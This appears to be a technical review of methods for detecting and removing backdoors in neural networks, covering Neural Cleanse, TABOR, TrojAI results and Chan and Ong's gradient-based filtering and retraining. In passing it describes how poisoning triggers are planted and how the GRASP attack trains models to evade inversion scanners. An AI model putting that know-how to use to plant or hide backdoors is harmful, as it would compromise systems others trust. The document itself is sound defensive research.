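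Neural Cleanse found 7 of the 40 backdoors. It missed 32, and in one model it detected a backdoor but identified the wrong class. It also incorrectly flagged the clean traffic-sign model as backdoored.

Its failures don't follow trigger size. On the traffic signs, it found exactly one backdoor at each of the five sizes. On the photographs, it missed a 100 × 100 square in the top-left corner, although the reported precision and recall imply that the recovered mask had a size of about 380, less than 1% of the picture. The masks for other classes must have been similarly small, or the index would have flagged this one. Guo, Wang and colleagues similarly explain that the search finds some pattern for every class, and that the accidental patterns looked too much like the planted ones to be separated by mask size.

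These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who detected white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels in the bottom-right corner of GTSRB pictures. In the *TABOR* experiments, Neural Cleanse missed all five white squares in that corner, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14. Both groups used networks with six convolutional layers and the attack from *BadNets*. The difference may come from the implementation or from variation between models, since Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs. In a deeper network, the *TABOR* experiments found that Neural Cleanse detected the 8 × 8 square it had missed in the shallower one.

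#### The added penalties

TABOR keeps the search for a mask and a pattern but adds four penalties to rule out accidental patterns:

- The first penalises large masks, and also any colour that the pattern contains outside the mask.
- The second penalises scattered patterns. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries, so one solid block costs less than the same number of isolated pixels.
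- The third erases the masked area from the clean picture and penalises the pattern if the model then fails to recognise the picture. This removes patterns that work by covering up the main object.
- The fourth shows the model the pattern alone, without the rest of the picture, and penalises it if the model doesn't answer with the target class. This removes parts of the pattern that contribute nothing.

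TABOR then compares the classes with the same MAD test, using a combined score instead of mask size. The score measures the pattern's area, how scattered it is, and how well it performs on success tests based on the same ideas as the penalties.

The penalties make TABOR more dependent on assumptions about the trigger. Guo, Wang and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of the picture, arguing that a trigger in the middle would cover the object and that attackers prefer simple triggers. All 40 test triggers fit this description. The experiments therefore show that TABOR can find compact triggers of various sizes in the corners, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find an overlay or a sticker in the middle of the scene.

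A detector can identify the target class without recovering the trigger. For a 20 × 20 logo on the photographs, TABOR's precision was 0.048 and its recall 0.011, so the recovered pattern was almost entirely in the wrong place, but the result still counted as a detection. TABOR also typically reported extra backdoors in infected models, leading to classes the attacker hadn't targeted. It raised no alarm on the two clean models in this comparison, but two are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

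In *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of the work, Guo, Wang and colleagues tested 112 networks on five datasets. They kept the penalty on overly large patterns and added a separate step to prune the recovered pattern. They also changed the outlier test, and report that the new test greatly improved detection even on Neural Cleanse's own patterns. Some of Neural Cleanse's failures therefore come from how it compares classes, and a better search alone would not fix them.

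### Improving the search itself

The anomaly index is only meaningful if each search finds a pattern close to the smallest one that works. Tao, Shen and colleagues showed in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that Neural Cleanse can return a much larger pattern than necessary. They took a normally trained ImageNet model with no planted backdoor and searched for a pattern that would make it classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The pattern from Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, yet it worked on only 28% of turtle pictures that the search hadn't used. Their method found a pattern of 822 pixels that worked on 70%.

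The pattern from Neural Cleanse generalised poorly because the search had used 50 pictures, with a target of 90% success on those. There was no backdoor to find, so this doesn't count as a miss. But Neural Cleanse identifies abnormally small patterns by comparing their sizes across classes, and poor searches make all these sizes unreliable.

Tao and colleagues trace the problem to the insertion formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern. A mask entry has a useful effect only if the pattern has the right colour at that pixel, and the colour matters only where the mask is above zero. Adjusting both at once creates many points where no small step improves the total, although a much better solution exists elsewhere, and the search often stops at one of them.

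Neural Cleanse also leaves many mask entries just above zero. In a CIFAR-10 model, it changed 725 pixels to make the model classify planes as dogs, with 66% success. Many of the changes were tiny, but removing them made the pattern fail. The improved method changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time.

That method has no mask. For each colour value, it uses one variable for an increase and another for a decrease, and passes both through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. In simplified form, the new value is

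x′ = x + 255 · ½(tanh(a) + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh(b) + 1)

with the result limited to the valid range of 0 to 255. When a is strongly negative, the increase is almost zero, and when a is strongly positive, it is almost 255. The variable b does the same for the decrease. Because the curve is flat at both ends, the search tends to leave a pixel alone or change it a great deal. A penalty on the total change then pushes most pixels towards no change.

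Across eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the average success rate on unseen pictures was 62%, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse, and the patterns were far smaller. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, an existing detector based on Neural Cleanse, its accuracy on 300 models from the TrojAI competition rose by only 2%. It was already close to 90%, so there was limited room to improve, but a much better search doesn't improve detection equally.

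The better search did help with one whole-image trigger. Neural Cleanse missed four published models backdoored with WaNet, the warping attack, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. The new search detected all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can reproduce. A trigger that covers the whole picture can therefore leave a small shortcut in the model that the original search may miss.

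*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports a related difficulty with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Neural Cleanse found patterns with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored classes, so success rates couldn't separate them. This is expected because the search adjusts λ until the pattern works. However, the mask size in the same results was about 9,900 in a clean model and between 570 and 4,900 in four backdoored ones, with the smallest mask for a blended trigger. Mask size may therefore still help identify backdoored models here, although these are too few models to show how reliable it is.

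### Searching from a suspicious picture

Neural Cleanse starts with clean pictures and looks for a change that makes the model assign them to the target class. In *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, Rah and Cho (2025) instead start with a picture that may already contain the trigger and look for the smallest change that makes the model assign it to each of the other classes. They expect the picture's true class to need abnormally little change, because most of the original object is still in the picture.

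Suppose a digit model reads a nine with a white square in the corner as a zero. The defender searches for changes that would make the model read the image as a one, a two, and so on up to nine. If the change needed for "nine" is much smaller than the rest, with an anomaly index above 2, the defender concludes that the image contains a trigger. The size of the trigger should matter less, because the defender measures the distance back to the true class instead of rebuilding the trigger.

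Rah and Cho tested this on the MNIST digits, with a poison ratio of 3%. All the poisoned pictures were nines labelled as zeros, with a white square in the bottom-right corner. They ran 50 tests for each trigger size.

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the picture | Detected by Neural Cleanse | Detected by Rah and Cho's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1% | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.5% | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
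| 3 × 3 | 1.1% | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 4 × 4 | 2.0% | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 16 × 16 | 32.7% | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

The two methods perform about equally well up to 4 × 4 pixels, but Neural Cleanse fails completely at 8 × 8. Wang and colleagues had reported that Neural Cleanse worked on the same dataset with triggers covering up to 18% of the picture, more than twice the area of an 8 × 8 trigger. The set-ups differ, since Rah and Cho poisoned only nines and searched for the trigger starting from nines, whereas the standard test in *Neural Cleanse* uses a trigger that works on any digit. Even so, the gap is large, which is another sign that the method's size limit depends heavily on the experiment.

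Unlike Neural Cleanse, the new method also needs a picture with the trigger in it. Someone inspecting a downloaded model before using it has no such picture. The method is therefore closer to a run-time check, and the table compares two different tasks.

Rah and Cho report how many triggered pictures the method caught, but give no false-alarm rate for clean ones. That rate matters because an untidy four can be close to a nine without any trigger, and the method might flag it. They tested only solid squares on simple black-and-white digits, with one base class and one target class. The results support the claim that the method works regardless of the size of a solid patch on these digits, but not that it would work for a faint overlay or on photographs.

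### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest body of evidence on inversion comes from TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. In the final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half the rounds.

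The report measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The table shows inversion results for the image rounds, listed by the university or institute leading each team. A dash means the report lists no inversion result for that team.

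| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

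In February 2021, AUCs in the same round ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, so the details of an inversion method matter a great deal. Even with an AUC of 0.93, most of the models a detector flags could be clean if backdoored models are rare among those a company downloads.

Purdue's K-Arm reduced the computation needed to search every class. It works on one class at a time and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it doesn't abandon the right class too early. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another earlier method. The speed of shrinking helped identify the target class. In one model, the target class had a larger mask than many other classes until the fifth round of the search, so a detector that compared only mask sizes before then would have missed it.

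SRI's TopoTrigger, designed for localized triggers, favours patterns made of few connected pieces and produces several different candidates for each model. A second network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then evaluates the candidates. This avoids a fixed threshold on mask size, but the defender needs a collection of labelled models. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models.

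Object detectors made the search much harder, because each picture contains many boxes and the attacker may have targeted any of them. Existing methods, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising boxes and pairs of classes. It also restricted the search to polygon-shaped triggers, on the grounds that a trigger for a real scene is usually a patch on an object. On 594 models, it averaged 0.94 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods.

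Inversion also worked on models other than image models. Purdue's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 in five rounds on text models, and two teams reached 1.00 in a round on large language models. Inversion was weaker on models that analyse network traffic, where SRI's AUC was 0.71. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

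Inversion can fail because it assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, where "small" refers to the features inside the network as well as pixels. Some TrojAI methods therefore search those internal features, which helps with triggers such as a change of image style. Inversion can also work poorly when several triggers lead to one class, or when a trigger looks like an ordinary part of the data. To reduce false alarms, Purdue's team added a check for whether a recovered pattern merely reflects the natural differences between two classes.

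An attacker who knows about inversion can also train the model to resist it. TrojAI researchers demonstrated this with GRASP, which changes how the model's output varies around triggered pictures so that a gradient-based search no longer leads to the trigger. The backdoor still worked and was no easier to stop with other kinds of defence.

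## Chan and Ong: finding poisoned images from input gradients

Trigger inversion examines a finished model. A defender who trained the model still has the training data and can look for the poisoned images in it instead. Chan and Ong do this by training a classifier on the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and then comparing the input gradients of the training images.

Unlike a user of Neural Cleanse, this defender needs no images known to be clean. The defender also doesn't have to know which classes the attacker used, how many images are poisoned, or how large the trigger is. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents an earlier method that works on the same kind of training set but needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

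### Why the trigger appears in the gradient

Chan and Ong assume that a poisoned image has an unusually large input gradient where the trigger lies. They motivate this with a very small network that separates two classes, −1 and +1. The first input value is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the others is almost as noisy but tends slightly towards the class label.

Suppose there are 900 of these other values, each with a mean of 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. One value alone is a weak predictor of the class, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right class more than 99.8% of the time.

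Two neurons are enough to compute this. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. One neuron is active when the average is negative and pushes the answer towards −1, and the other is active when the average is positive and pushes it towards +1. Every first-layer weight on the 900 values has magnitude 1/900, and each neuron's output weight has magnitude 1.

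The attacker takes examples of class −1, sets the first value to 5 and labels them +1. The other 900 values still average −0.1, so the two neurons classify these examples as −1, which doesn't match the new label. To fit them, the network needs a third neuron that responds to the first value. Suppose this neuron stays inactive until the first value exceeds 3, which noise alone rarely causes. With a first-layer weight of 1/900, its output on a poisoned example is (5 − 3)/900, or about 0.002. Its output weight must be above 45 to outweigh the −0.1 from the other values.

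The gradient for an input value is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's first-layer weight times its output weight. For a poisoned example, the gradient at the first value is therefore at least 45/900 = 0.05 in size, compared with 1/900 ≈ 0.001 at each of the others. For a clean example, the gradient at the first value is zero because the third neuron is off.

Chan and Ong emphasise the large output weight, but its size depends on the choice of 1/900 for the first-layer weight. A network could use a bigger first-layer weight and a smaller output weight. Only their product affects the gradient, and it has to exceed 0.05 in either case, because one input value must outweigh 900 others. So the conclusion about the gradient holds even if no single weight is large.

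The example has two other limitations. First, Chan and Ong chose the weights by hand, so it shows that such a network would fit the poisoned data, but not that training would produce one. The apparently trigger-specific filters that Gu and colleagues found are better evidence that it would. Second, the trigger is a single input value, as in the one-pixel attack. An overlay spreads its effect over thousands of values, so none of them needs a large gradient.

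In a real network, the gradient of a single poisoned image is too noisy to show the trigger, so Chan and Ong look for what the gradients of many images have in common.

### Extracting the poison signal

They model the input gradient z of an image labelled with the target class as

z = θμ + g

Here μ is the poison signal, a fixed vector with 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10. The number θ is 1 if the image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and g is random noise with mean zero and the same variance η in every direction. The poison ratio ε is the fraction of images in the target class that are poisoned, which is 1/11 in the main experiments.

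The defender doesn't know θ for any image, so they can't simply average the poisoned gradients. But they can compute the second-moment matrix Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of zᵢzⱼ over the images. Multiplying out the model gives three kinds of terms:

zzᵀ = θ²μμᵀ + θ(μgᵀ + gμᵀ) + ggᵀ

Since θ is always 0 or 1, θ² equals θ and averages ε. The middle terms average zero because the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on θ. The last term averages ηI, where I is the identity matrix. The result is

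Σ = εμμᵀ + ηI

To see what this matrix reveals, take any direction v of length 1 and project every gradient onto it. The average squared projection is

vᵀΣv = ε(μ·v)² + η

The noise adds η to the average squared projection in every direction, and the poisoned images add the most when v points along μ, so the average is largest in the direction of the poison signal. Equivalently, μ is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, ε‖μ‖² + η, where ‖μ‖ is the norm (length) of μ. All the other eigenvalues are η. Chan and Ong prove this for any poison ratio and any signal norm above zero.

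The trigger's area doesn't appear in this result. If the signal of a one-pixel trigger has three entries of 0.32, its norm is √(3 × 0.32²) ≈ 0.55. An overlay whose signal has 3,072 entries of 0.01 has the same norm, so the matrix reveals it equally well, although each entry is 32 times smaller. An overlay therefore doesn't have the disadvantage here that it has with Neural Cleanse.

The area could still matter indirectly, by changing the strength of the signal the network learns. Chan and Ong's tables allow a rough estimate of the norm, from the average projection of the suspected images when the loss uses the base-class label. This estimate ranges from 0.09 to 0.35 for the overlays and from 0.28 to 0.83 for the single pixels. The overlays are also fainter, so area may not be the reason for the difference.

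Chan and Ong also compared the extracted vectors with the real triggers by eye. When they included the poisoned images, the vector resembled the trigger in position and content, but it did not when they used only the clean images of the target class.

#### From features to gradients

Tran and colleagues had already used the top direction to find poisoned images, but in the network's internal features, the values that a late layer computes from an image. When they added backdoored images of cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, a measure of the spread along the top direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031, so the poisoned images had added variation mainly along one direction.

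The same test failed on the raw pixels, even when the trigger was always in the same place, because natural variation between pictures hid it. Tran and colleagues concluded that the network has to amplify the trigger first. An input gradient depends on the network's learned weights, so it can reflect that amplification. It can also show where the trigger is, since it has one entry per pixel value.

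Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use the gradient of the loss with respect to an inner layer's activations instead of the input pixels. For each image, they measure the angle between this gradient and that of a reference image. Like Chan and Ong's method, theirs assumes that the gradients of poisoned and clean images differ in direction, but it doesn't provide a picture of the trigger as pixel gradients do.

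#### How strong the signal must be

The theorem's condition that the norm be above zero is enough only if the defender knows Σ exactly. In practice they estimate a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns from 5,500 images, and the estimate has a top eigenvector even if there is no signal at all. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the strength at which a real signal emerges from this kind of noise. In Chan and Ong's notation, the condition is approximately

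ε‖μ‖²/η > √(n/N)

where n is the number of entries in each gradient and N the number of images. Below this limit, the top eigenvector of the estimate is essentially unrelated to the signal.

For 3,072 entries and 5,500 images, the right-hand side is about 0.75. Chan and Ong scale every gradient to length 1, so if the noise is equal in all directions, η is about 1/3,072 and the signal's norm must exceed about 0.05. All 18 estimates from their experiments exceed this, and the smallest is 0.09.

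Poisoning fewer images raises the limit. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the norm would have to exceed about 0.16. Eight of the nine overlay signals would still exceed this if their norms stayed the same, but a network trained on so few poisoned images may also learn a weaker signal.

The noise in real gradients may also differ between directions, as Bandeira and colleagues discuss for real datasets in general. If the gradients of clean dog images vary a lot along one direction, perhaps because dogs' faces tend to be in the same part of the picture, that direction can have the largest average squared projection even when there is a backdoor. Chan and Ong's theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so experiments have to show whether it does.

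### Identifying the target class

The defender doesn't know which class to examine, so they run the same procedure on all of them:

1. For each image labelled with the class, compute the input gradient, using that label in the loss, and scale it to length 1.
2. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix and compute its first right singular vector. This is the top eigenvector of the estimated Σ.
3. Project each gradient onto this vector, which gives one number per image.
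4. Fit a two-cluster Gaussian mixture to these numbers. This treats them as coming from two bell curves and assigns each image to the more likely one.
5. Measure how far apart the clusters are with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the numbers in one cluster would have to move to match those in the other.

Scaling the gradients prevents an image with a very large gradient from dominating the matrix. It also makes the method rely on where the gradient is concentrated within an image, rather than on whether poisoned images have larger gradients overall.

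In a clean class, the projections should form one group around zero. The Gaussian mixture still splits them into two clusters, but these should be close together. In the target class, the clean images should be near zero and the poisoned images should form a separate group. The class whose clusters are farthest apart is therefore the suspected target class.

Chan and Ong tested nine pairs of base and target classes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, once with an overlay and once with a single pixel. The target class had the largest distance in all 18 experiments. The table shows the overlay results. The last column is the target class's distance divided by the mean distance of the other nine classes. Chan and Ong propose comparing this ratio with a threshold.

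| Base class → target class | Distance in the target class | Largest distance in another class | Ratio to the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 0.0427 | 0.0032 (car) | 20 |
| Ship → frog | 0.1030 | 0.0186 (ship) | 24 |
| Car → cat | 0.0454 | 0.0043 (car) | 18 |
| Plane → bird | 0.0824 | 0.0044 (plane) | 35 |
| Horse → deer | 0.0655 | 0.0161 (horse) | 15 |
| Truck → bird | 0.0156 | 0.0096 (truck) | 5.0 |
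| Cat → horse | 0.0995 | 0.0111 (cat) | 29 |
| Dog → cat | 0.0612 | 0.0034 (ship) | 27 |
| Car → dog | 0.00365 | 0.00360 (car) | 1.4 |

Most of the margins were very large, but in the last experiment the method chose correctly by only 0.00005. For the single-pixel triggers, the ratio ranged from 2.4 to 104.

Picking the most suspicious class is only useful if the defender knows there is an attack. A defender who doesn't know needs the threshold, and Chan and Ong give no value for it. They also don't test a dataset without a backdoor, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Detecting the attack in the last experiment would require a threshold below about 1.4. If the target class is left out of the first experiment, the distance for the unpoisoned car class is 1.6 times the mean of the remaining eight. A threshold low enough to catch every attack in the table might therefore flag many clean datasets.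 A threshold of 4 would miss one of the nine overlays and one of the nine single-pixel attacks.

The base class was the runner-up in seven of the nine overlay experiments. Chan and Ong don't discuss this result. One possible explanation for the result is that some clean base-class images also respond to the trigger's direction, since adding the trigger would change the network's prediction for them. The model z = θμ + g doesn't allow for this, because it gives clean images no poison signal.

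### Identifying the base class and filtering again

The smaller cluster in the target class contains the suspected poisoned images. To find which class they came from, the defender computes their gradients again with each of the other nine labels in the loss. For each label, the defender extracts a new top direction and averages the suspects' projections onto it. The label whose average is largest in absolute value is the suspected base class.

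A network might classify a picture of a ship as a frog because the picture contains a trigger. With the label "ship", the gradient measures which pixel changes would make the network more or less likely to classify the picture as a ship. The picture already looks like a ship apart from the trigger, so the changes that matter most are at the trigger. With the label "truck", the gradient also depends on the features that distinguish trucks from frogs, and less of it lies along the poison signal. Even the label "frog" is less useful than "ship", because the picture lacks the ordinary features of a frog.

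The base class had the largest average in all 18 experiments, though sometimes by a small margin. When the overlay made the model classify cats as horses, for example, the average was 0.332 with the label "cat" and 0.310 with the label "frog".

Once the defender knows the base class, they can search better for the poisoned images. They compute gradients for all the images in the target class, using the base-class label, and repeat the projection and clustering. The smaller cluster is the final set of suspected images. This assumes that fewer than half the images in the target class are poisoned. If most were, the method would keep the poisoned images and remove the clean ones.

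The change of label improved sensitivity in all 18 experiments. In the first overlay experiment, where the base class was cat and the target class dog, sensitivity rose from 63.8% to 94.6%, so the defender would find 473 of the 500 poisoned images instead of 319. Specificity also rose, from 98.0% to 99.4%.

The most striking improvement was in the experiment that turned cars into dogs, where the method had barely identified the target class. The first clustering had a sensitivity of 61.6% and a specificity of 85.3%, so it would have flagged about 308 poisoned images and 735 clean ones. If Chan and Ong used this cluster to look for the base class, as their algorithm prescribes, they identified the class correctly from a set that was only 30% poisoned. The second clustering reached 93.6% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity. The clean images in the first set may explain why this experiment had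 the lowest estimated signal norm, 0.09, since they would have pulled the average projection towards zero.

These results also test the noise model. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the projections of clean images would have a standard deviation of about √(1/3,072) ≈ 0.018. The estimated signal in the first overlay experiment is 0.324, or 18 standard deviations from zero. Clusters that far apart should hardly overlap, yet the final filter missed 27 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 30 clean ones. The noise must be stronger in some directions than in others, or the signal must vary from one poisoned image to another. The method still works well, but the theorem describes real gradients only loosely.

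Chan and Ong go on to relabel the suspects and retrain the network to remove the backdoor.

### Testing the clustering guarantee

Chan and Ong also prove a limit on the number of images the method misclassifies. In their theorem, every gradient has length 1, N is the number of images in the target class and n the number of entries in each gradient. For any tolerance t between 0 and 1,

errors ≤ c₂Nt(1/‖μ‖ + η/(ε‖μ‖³))

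with a probability of at least

1 − 2n · exp(−c₁Nt²S/(1 + S)), where S = ε‖μ‖² + η

The theorem doesn't give values for the constants c₁ and c₂. A smaller t lowers the limit on the errors but also lowers the probability that the limit holds.

Chan and Ong point out that the limit falls to zero as the norm of the signal μ goes to infinity, but under the theorem's assumptions the norm can't exceed 1. The signal is the average gradient of the poisoned images, and each of those gradients has length 1. In the best case, all the poisoned images have the same gradient and the norm is exactly 1.

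The experiments had 5,500 images in the target class, 3,072 entries per gradient and a poison ratio of 1/11. Suppose the norm is 1 and both constants are 1. S is then about 0.091, and the probability is

1 − 6,144 · exp(−460t²)

This is zero or negative, and so guarantees nothing, until t reaches about 0.138. At that value the limit on the errors is

5,500 × 0.138 × 1.003 ≈ 760

For the limit to hold with 95% probability, t has to be about 0.16, which allows about 880 errors, more than the 500 a defender would make by calling every image clean.

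The guarantee is much weaker for realistic signals. At a signal of 0.825, the strongest estimated for a single-pixel trigger, it allows at least 1,100 errors. At 0.324, the estimate for the first overlay, it allows about 7,000, more than the number of images in the class. That experiment produced fewer than 60 errors.

Setting the constants to 1 understates the limit on errors. The proof uses two standard results with known constants. The first, the matrix Bernstein inequality, limits how far the estimated Σ is likely to be from the true one. *Poison as a Cure* does not specify its constant, but *Extreme Compressive Sampling for Covariance Estimation* (2015) states a version with explicit numbers. The second, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far the top eigenvector can move when the matrix changes slightly. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth,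 2014) gives its constant as 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, whereas Chan and Ong give 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. With the explicit constants, the limit at a norm of 1 rises from 760 to roughly 3,000 errors.

More data would help, because the limit on the share of errors falls as the square root of N grows. With the constants at 1 and the same poison ratio, the target class would need about 12,700 images for the guarantee to beat the do-nothing answer at a norm of 1, and about 1.1 million at a norm of 0.324.

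The proof also doesn't account for how noise in individual images affects their classification, and more data can't fix this. To turn the eigenvector's error into a number of misclassified images, Chan and Ong divide each projection by the signal's norm, so that poisoned images average 1 and clean images average 0. They then treat every image as if it had exactly its group's average. This leaves out errors where a poisoned image's own noise puts it among the clean ones, even when the defender knows the right direction. The theorem therefore limits only the errors that come from estimating the direction badly, while some of the errors in the experiments may come from noise in individual images. The Gaussian mixture, which makes the actual decision, doesn't appear in the proof.

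Tran and colleagues give a more useful guarantee under similar assumptions. It applies to two groups of vectors, each with variance at most σ² in every direction, where the smaller group makes up a share ε of the total. If the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along the top direction misses less than a share ε of the smaller group and wrongly flags less than a share ε of the larger one. In Chan and Ong's model, σ² is η and the distance between the averages is the signal's norm, so the norm must be at least about 0.15. All nine single-pixel estimates and eight of the nine overlay estimates meet this condition.

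With a poison ratio of 1/11, the defender would miss at most 45 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flag at most 454 of the 5,000 clean ones. Doing nothing would lead to about the same number of errors, since all 500 poisoned images would be missed, but the defender would catch more than 90% of them while losing some clean images. This version of the result assumes that the defender knows the true averages and variances and that the noise stays below η in every direction. The filtering results give some reason to doubt the assumption about noise.

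## Chan and Ong: retraining, results and limits

Once the filter has run, the defender knows the suspected target and base classes and has a set of images that probably contain the trigger. Chan and Ong use these to repair the trained network instead of training a new one.

### Repairing the network

The defender changes the labels of the filtered images to the base class. If the attacker labelled ships as frogs, the defender labels these images as ships again but leaves the trigger on them. The network then has hundreds of examples with the trigger that aren't labelled "frog".

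The defender also adds the trigger to the images of every class except the target class, and keeps their labels. They don't have the trigger itself, so they use the extracted signal. For each of the nine classes, they compute the input gradients of the filtered images with that class as the label in the loss, scale them to length 1 and take the top direction v. Every image x in the class then becomes

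x′ = clip(x + ρv)

where clip cuts off values outside the valid range and ρ sets the strength. Chan and Ong use ρ = 500. They extract v from the filtered images alone because the result looks more like the real trigger than a direction extracted from the whole target class. They put each class's own label in the loss so that v doesn't carry ordinary features of the target class into the other classes.

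The vector v always has length 1, so its effect is more visible when it is concentrated on fewer values. Chan and Ong don't state the pixel scale, but multiplying v by 500 makes sense for values from 0 to 255. If v is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each changes by 500/√3,072 ≈ 9, which is fainter than the original overlay. If v is spread evenly over just one pixel's three colour values, each would change by 500/√3 ≈ 289, which exceeds the full range, so the pixel reaches its limit.

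The algorithm does not specify the sign of the top direction v, so anyone reimplementing this step has to choose between v and −v, which are equally valid top directions. The gradient of a triggered ship's loss with the label "ship" points towards a stronger trigger, because a stronger trigger makes "ship" less likely. Adding v with the sign that matches the average gradient therefore strengthens the trigger, while the opposite sign would weaken it or produce its negative.

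The network then trains on the altered dataset for one epoch, a single pass through the images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) had already proposed relabelling poisoned images and continuing to train in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They tried it on a digit classifier with a third of its data poisoned. The error rate on clean and triggered images together fell from 31–35% per class to 1.6% or less. This took 14 epochs on the relabelled images alone, while training from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset.

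Chan and Ong add the step of pasting the pattern into examples from the other classes. They report no experiment with relabelling alone, so it isn't clear how much this step contributes.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chan and Ong tested the repair on the same 18 attacks. They chose the colour and position of each single-pixel trigger at random and took the overlays from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes.

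The filter's errors affect what the network learns during the repair. In the overlay attack that turned cats into dogs, relabelling restores the correct label to 473 of the 500 poisoned cats, but it leaves the other 27 labelled "dog" and mislabels 30 real dogs as "cat".

Such a small number of leftover poisoned images is probably harmless. In one case reported by Tran and colleagues, 57 poisoned images survived their filter, and the retrained network assigned 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

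To test the repair, Chan and Ong added the trigger to all 1,000 test images of the base class. The table shows the percentage that the network classified correctly before and after retraining.

| Base class → target class | Overlay, before | Overlay, after | Single pixel, before | Single pixel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 4.6 | 88.6 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
| Ship → frog | 11.3 | 97.6 | 0.4 | 95.9 |
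| Car → cat | 2.5 | 95.3 | 0.4 | 86.0 |
| Plane → bird | 16.5 | 95.3 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| Horse → deer | 1.2 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 96.4 |
| Truck → bird | 5.0 | 97.3 | 2.0 | 96.4 |
| Cat → horse | 16.6 | 90.8 | 1.0 | 81.4 |
| Dog → cat | 12.5 | 87.8 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| Car → dog | 9.6 | 96.1 | 3.0 | 98.2 |

The repair worked in every case. Accuracy on the full clean test set was 95.0% to 95.5% before the repair and fell by at most one percentage point.

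Most of the lower figures come from attacks on cats and dogs, which networks confuse even without a backdoor. In one attack with "cat" as the target class, Tran and colleagues found that a network trained on clean data classified 8% of the triggered pictures as cats. Chan and Ong don't report separate accuracy figures for clean pictures of cats and dogs, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the trigger.

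That explanation doesn't fit the single-pixel attack that turned cars into cats. After the repair, the network still misclassified 14% of triggered cars, although Chan and Ong report a remaining attack success rate of 3.7% for this pair. If both figures come from the same network, it classified about 10% of the triggered cars as neither cars nor cats. The retraining may have caused this by adding a strong pattern to eight classes besides cars. A defender who measured only the attack success rate would miss these errors.

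#### Fewer poisoned images and a second network

Chan and Ong repeated the experiments with 5% of the base class (250 images) poisoned, and also with a VGG19 network at the original 10%. The table again shows the percentage of triggered images classified correctly, averaged over each set of nine attacks.

| Network and share of base class poisoned | Trigger | Average before | Average after | Lowest after |
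|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10% | Overlay | 8.9 | 93.7 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18, 10% | Single pixel | 1.1 | 92.1 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-18, 5% | Overlay | 21.6 | 90.8 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-18, 5% | Single pixel | 2.1 | 94.3 | 87.9 |
| VGG19, 10% | Overlay | 17.1 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| VGG19, 10% | Single pixel | 1.9 | 89.6 | 73.5 |

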